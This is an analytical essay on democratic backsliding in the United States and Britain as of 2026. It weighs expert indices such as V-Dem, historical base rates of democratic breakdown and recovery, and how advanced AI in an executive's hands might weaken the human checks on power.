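The exponent lowers the scores of countries with middling elections, so an E of 0.5 counts as 0.33. The last term multiplies the two scores, so good courts add less where elections are bad. In 2025 the United States had an E of 0.74 and an L of 0.75. The three terms are about 0.16, 0.19 and 0.23, which add up to 0.58. This matches the published score of 0.57 apart from rounding.

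V-Dem also identifies "episodes" of decline. An episode starts when a country's electoral score falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the falls add up to more than 0.1. This rule avoids false alarms, but it is slow to register gradual declines. If a country's score fell by 0.02 a year, it would take at least five years to reach the threshold, and the government might win another election in the meantime. Nord and colleagues measure Britain's current decline from 2020 and Croatia's from 2012, yet both countries joined the list only in the March 2026 report.

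### The latest scores

| Country | Liberal democracy index, end of 2025 | World rank | In an episode of decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 9 | No |
| Germany | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 15 | No |
| Britain | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 30 | Yes, measured from 2020 |
| United States | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 51 | Yes, measured from 2023 |

The ranges extend one standard deviation either way, so France and Germany are effectively level, but the gap between either of them and the United States is much too large to be noise.

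V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem puts the 2025 figure between 0.51 and 0.62 with 68 percent probability. Out of 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789, only 36 show a larger one-year drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

The American decline comes mainly from weaker media freedom and from Congress's failure to hold the president to account, with smaller losses in the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. Congress's score fell furthest. Nord and colleagues report that legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Free expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. Over the same period, oversight of the executive, measured on a separate scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Congress had the same constitutional powers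 throughout but became less willing to use them against a president of the majority's own party, and that willingness is the third test of a check.

In Britain, the decline comes largely from lower scores for free expression and the media. This is worrying in itself, but it is weak evidence about whether Parliament or the courts would stop a minister.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) is less severe about the United States than V-Dem is. It gives the country 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it "Free". It blames the decline on legislative dysfunction, executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker anticorruption safeguards. According to Democracy Without Borders, the United States has lost 12 points since 2005, compared with an average loss of four in the European Union. Freedom House's score differs from V-Dem's probably in part because it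 adds up answers to 25 questions, many of them on matters that changed little in 2025.

Bright Line Watch, an American research group, asks political scientists to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Early in 2026 about 600 of them gave it an average of 57, down from 67, according to The New Republic's *A Shocking Third Report Gives U.S. Democracy Another Terrible Score*. By July the rating had improved. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the US rating was closest to those of Poland (63) and Mexico (60), and well below those of Britain (83) and Canada (88). The group warned that the improvement might not last.

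None of these figures accounts for the November midterms. V-Dem rescores election quality only in election years, so its 2025 election-quality scores still reflect the 2024 election. Its next annual release should cover the midterms, but the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so any change in how it treats the president would first appear in the 2027 data. Until then, anyone assessing the United States will have to watch congressional committees directly.

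### The measurement dispute

All three sources rely on judgement, and the people making those judgements can be wrong in the same direction. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng checked the global trend using things anyone could count, such as how often incumbents lose elections, how often leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists are in prison. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade.

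Little and Meng considered two explanations for the gap. Experts who keep reading that democracy is in trouble may have started to rate countries more harshly, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that do not show up in such counts. Little and Meng could not rule out the second explanation, but argued that the existing evidence did not establish it.

Coder bias is a reasonable worry, because politics strongly affects how ordinary people rate democracy, and scholars have political views too. In autumn 2025 the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of American democracy was the largest since Bright Line Watch began asking in 2017, according to Dartmouth's *U.S. Democracy Rankings Remain Stable But With a Red Flag* (2025).

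Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that countable facts cover only part of democracy and involve choices about what to count. An incumbent's defeat shows that an election was competitive, but not that the courts are independent or that the press can report freely. The researchers also looked for evidence that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time and found little.

In a commentary printed in V-Dem's *Democracy Report*, four of the project's five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". They object to averages weighted by population, which let India or the United States drive a global trend. When every country counts equally, the average liberal democracy score barely moved in 2025, from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They also find that the quality of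 elections, where countries still hold them, has stayed roughly flat for a decade, which is close to what Little and Meng found.

But the four do not dispute the US figures, and they call the US decline "the big story". It is therefore possible to doubt that there is a global wave of backsliding and still accept that US checks weakened in 2025.

The countable indicators are less suited to judging checks on executive use of AI because they are best at detecting trouble with elections, whereas an executive misusing AI would first have to get past committees, auditors and judges. Some failures of these checks can also be counted. An assessor could record how many inspectors general a president has dismissed, how many court orders agencies have disobeyed and how many subpoenas have gone unanswered, then see whether the expert scores move the same way.

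### How often democracies break down

Rich, old democracies have very rarely collapsed. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. In 2023 Daniel Treisman used newer data and found that breakdowns cluster in poorer and younger democracies, and that, judging by history, the risk for a country like the United States is extremely low.

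Even a low yearly risk of democratic breakdown adds up. If the risk is p each year, the chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years is 1 − (1 − p)^20. For illustration, a risk of 0.2 percent a year gives 3.9 percent over 20 years, and 1 percent a year gives 18.2 percent. Those two yearly rates are very hard to distinguish using historical data, because there have been few rich democracies and almost none has failed.

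The result also depends on what counts as failure. V-Dem classed Hungary as a liberal democracy when Orbán took office in 2010 and has classed it as an autocracy since 2018. By that measure, democracy broke down in a country far richer than Argentina was in 1975. But Hungarians voted Orbán's government out in April 2026, so anyone who defines democracy by whether voters can remove the government would say that Hungary's democracy never fully broke down.

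In a 2021 study, Vanessa Boese and colleagues divided democratic survival into two stages. The first is avoiding a serious decline, and the second is stopping a decline before it ends in breakdown. In any given year since 1900, most democracies avoided a decline, but once one started, only about one in five escaped breakdown.

Wealth helped countries avoid a democratic decline, but Boese and colleagues found no sign that it helped their democracies survive one. Democracies with strong judicial constraints on the executive were more likely to survive. Treisman's reassuring estimate is therefore most relevant to France and Germany, which V-Dem does not list as declining. The United States and Britain have already entered an episode of decline by V-Dem's rule, so a low base rate for rich countries in general is less informative about them.

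Most of the countries behind the four in five collapse rate were poorer than the United States and Britain and had been democracies for a much shorter time, so it would be a mistake to apply that rate to either. American courts also still score 0.84 for constraining the executive after the decline of 2025.

The *Democracy Report* has a newer figure that looks less alarming. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 started as democracies, and 15 of those (54 percent) have already broken down. This share is not the probability that a declining democracy will fail, because the list leaves out countries whose decline has ended, including South Korea, which recovered. It also includes eight democracies that V-Dem identified only this year or last, whose outcomes are still unknown.

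### Reversals, and how long they last

Many countries recover from democratic decline, sometimes after democracy has broken down. Marina Nord and colleagues at V-Dem found in 2025 that about half of all declines since 1900 became "U-turns", in which democracy starts improving again within five years. In the past 30 years, the share was 73 percent. Most countries that made a U-turn returned to at least their earlier level of democracy.

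This is compatible with the finding that only one in five declining democracies avoids breakdown, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it a few years later, as Bolivia did after its annulled election of 2019. Even a temporary loss matters for AI, because a few years of unchecked rule might be enough to build a system that the next government cannot easily dismantle.

Recoveries may also be short. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr followed recent U-turns for longer and reported in 2025 that roughly nine in ten did not last. Of the ten U-turns on the current V-Dem list, Zambia has already returned to the autocratic category under the government that was expected to restore its democracy, and Poland still scores below its 2015 level.

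The United States also made a partial recovery. Nord and colleagues show that its score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 in Trump's first term, rose to 0.79 by 2023, and then dropped to 0.57. The checks that survived the first term did not get much stronger before the second.

Nord and colleagues point to courts, legislatures and election officials that still work as helping to reverse democratic decline, together with a united opposition, independent media and sustained peaceful protest. Most of these U-turns happen around the end of a leader's first electoral cycle. The American midterms came two years into Trump's second term, which is early by this standard. Javier Corrales of Amherst College argues in an interview published as ECPS's *Prof. Corrales* that even heavily manipulated elections can still remove leaders who erode democracy.

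Whether a democracy survives also depends partly on luck. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived attacks by their own leaders with similar ones that did not. Leaders in both groups used similar tactics against the media, civil society and the courts. In the democracies that survived, leaders lost their positions because they made serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly avoided such mistakes or limited the damage, often with populist appeals to ethnic identity.

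### Does the record apply to advanced AI?

Every government in these datasets relied on people to govern. Leaders who tried to weaken democracy and failed did so partly because officials stalled, crowds protested, or advisers misjudged the public mood. Advanced AI could weaken each of these constraints by doing the work of officials who refuse, helping police identify protest organisers, and giving a leader better advice than Chávez or Orbán had. If democracy's survival has often depended on leaders' mistakes, Forethought's concern about exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist deserves more attention than it usually gets.

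The historical rate may therefore understate the risk, but nobody knows by how much. If the yearly risk of breakdown stayed at 0.2 percent, the risk over 20 years would be 3.9 percent. If advanced AI doubled the yearly risk for the second ten years, the 20-year risk would be 5.8 percent. If AI multiplied it by ten for those years instead, the 20-year risk would be about 20 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the multiplier, which researchers cannot estimate from any past case.

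One good reason to resist large multipliers is that people have predicted the collapse of Western democracy many times. *The Crisis of Democracy*, a 1975 report for the Trilateral Commission, quoted a remark attributed to the former German chancellor Willy Brandt that Western Europe had only 20 or 30 years of democracy left. Within a decade, Spain, Portugal and Greece had become stable democracies. In 1983, six years before the Berlin Wall fell, *How Democracies Perish* by the French writer Jean-François Revel argued that the West was losing to Soviet communism.

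Recent pessimistic forecasts also have a mixed record. According to Dartmouth, the political scientists Bright Line Watch surveyed in autumn 2025 expected American democracy's score to fall further by 2027. Their ratings had risen by July 2026, though the forecast may still prove correct.

Experts have also missed real collapses. Before Chávez, many regarded Venezuela as a model for the rest of Latin America. Most of the failed predictions were based on worries about inflation, strikes or the Soviet Union, none of which reduced a government's need for soldiers and clerks. Those failures are a reason to distrust confident timelines, but they are weak evidence against the argument that AI could reduce that need.

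The American decline was also faster. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline as large as the American one of 2024 and 2025 took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India. Opponents in those countries had time to organise and still mostly lost for years. The American case shows that democracy can decline quickly even while people, rather than AI, do nearly all of the government's work.

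### Erosion before AI and erosion because of it

An executive can weaken the checks before it acquires advanced AI, or it can use AI to weaken them. The evidence for the first is strong. Nord and colleagues attribute the American decline to the conduct of Congress, pressure on the courts and the press, and the removal of officials. None of this depended on AI. A president who gains much more capable systems in 2027 or 2028 will face only the oversight that remains by then.

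Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI laws which rely on a cooperative executive are brittle, and that legislators should write them to work under a hostile one. One example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would let an employee take a retaliation complaint to federal court if the Labor Department has not ruled on it within 180 days. A hostile department could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline, but it could not block the case by doing nothing.

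There is almost no evidence that AI has itself caused backsliding in a democracy. Peterson describes how a successor could exploit AI-based review, but his account is a formal model and he offers no case in which this has happened. The best data come from a dictatorship, China, where a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and places that had bought more then had fewer protests. This suggests that AI can weaken protest, one of the forces behind past recoveries. But facial recognition is much narrower than the general-purpose systems now in use, and Chinese protesters had no independent court or opposition party to turn to.

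The lack of evidence is only mildly comforting, because few governments have had capable AI for long and the most worrying uses would be secret. V-Dem's experts could not lower a government's score for secretly running the ranking model on its critics until somebody exposed it. The project recalculates scores for earlier years with every release, so the decline might appear in the data several years after it happened.
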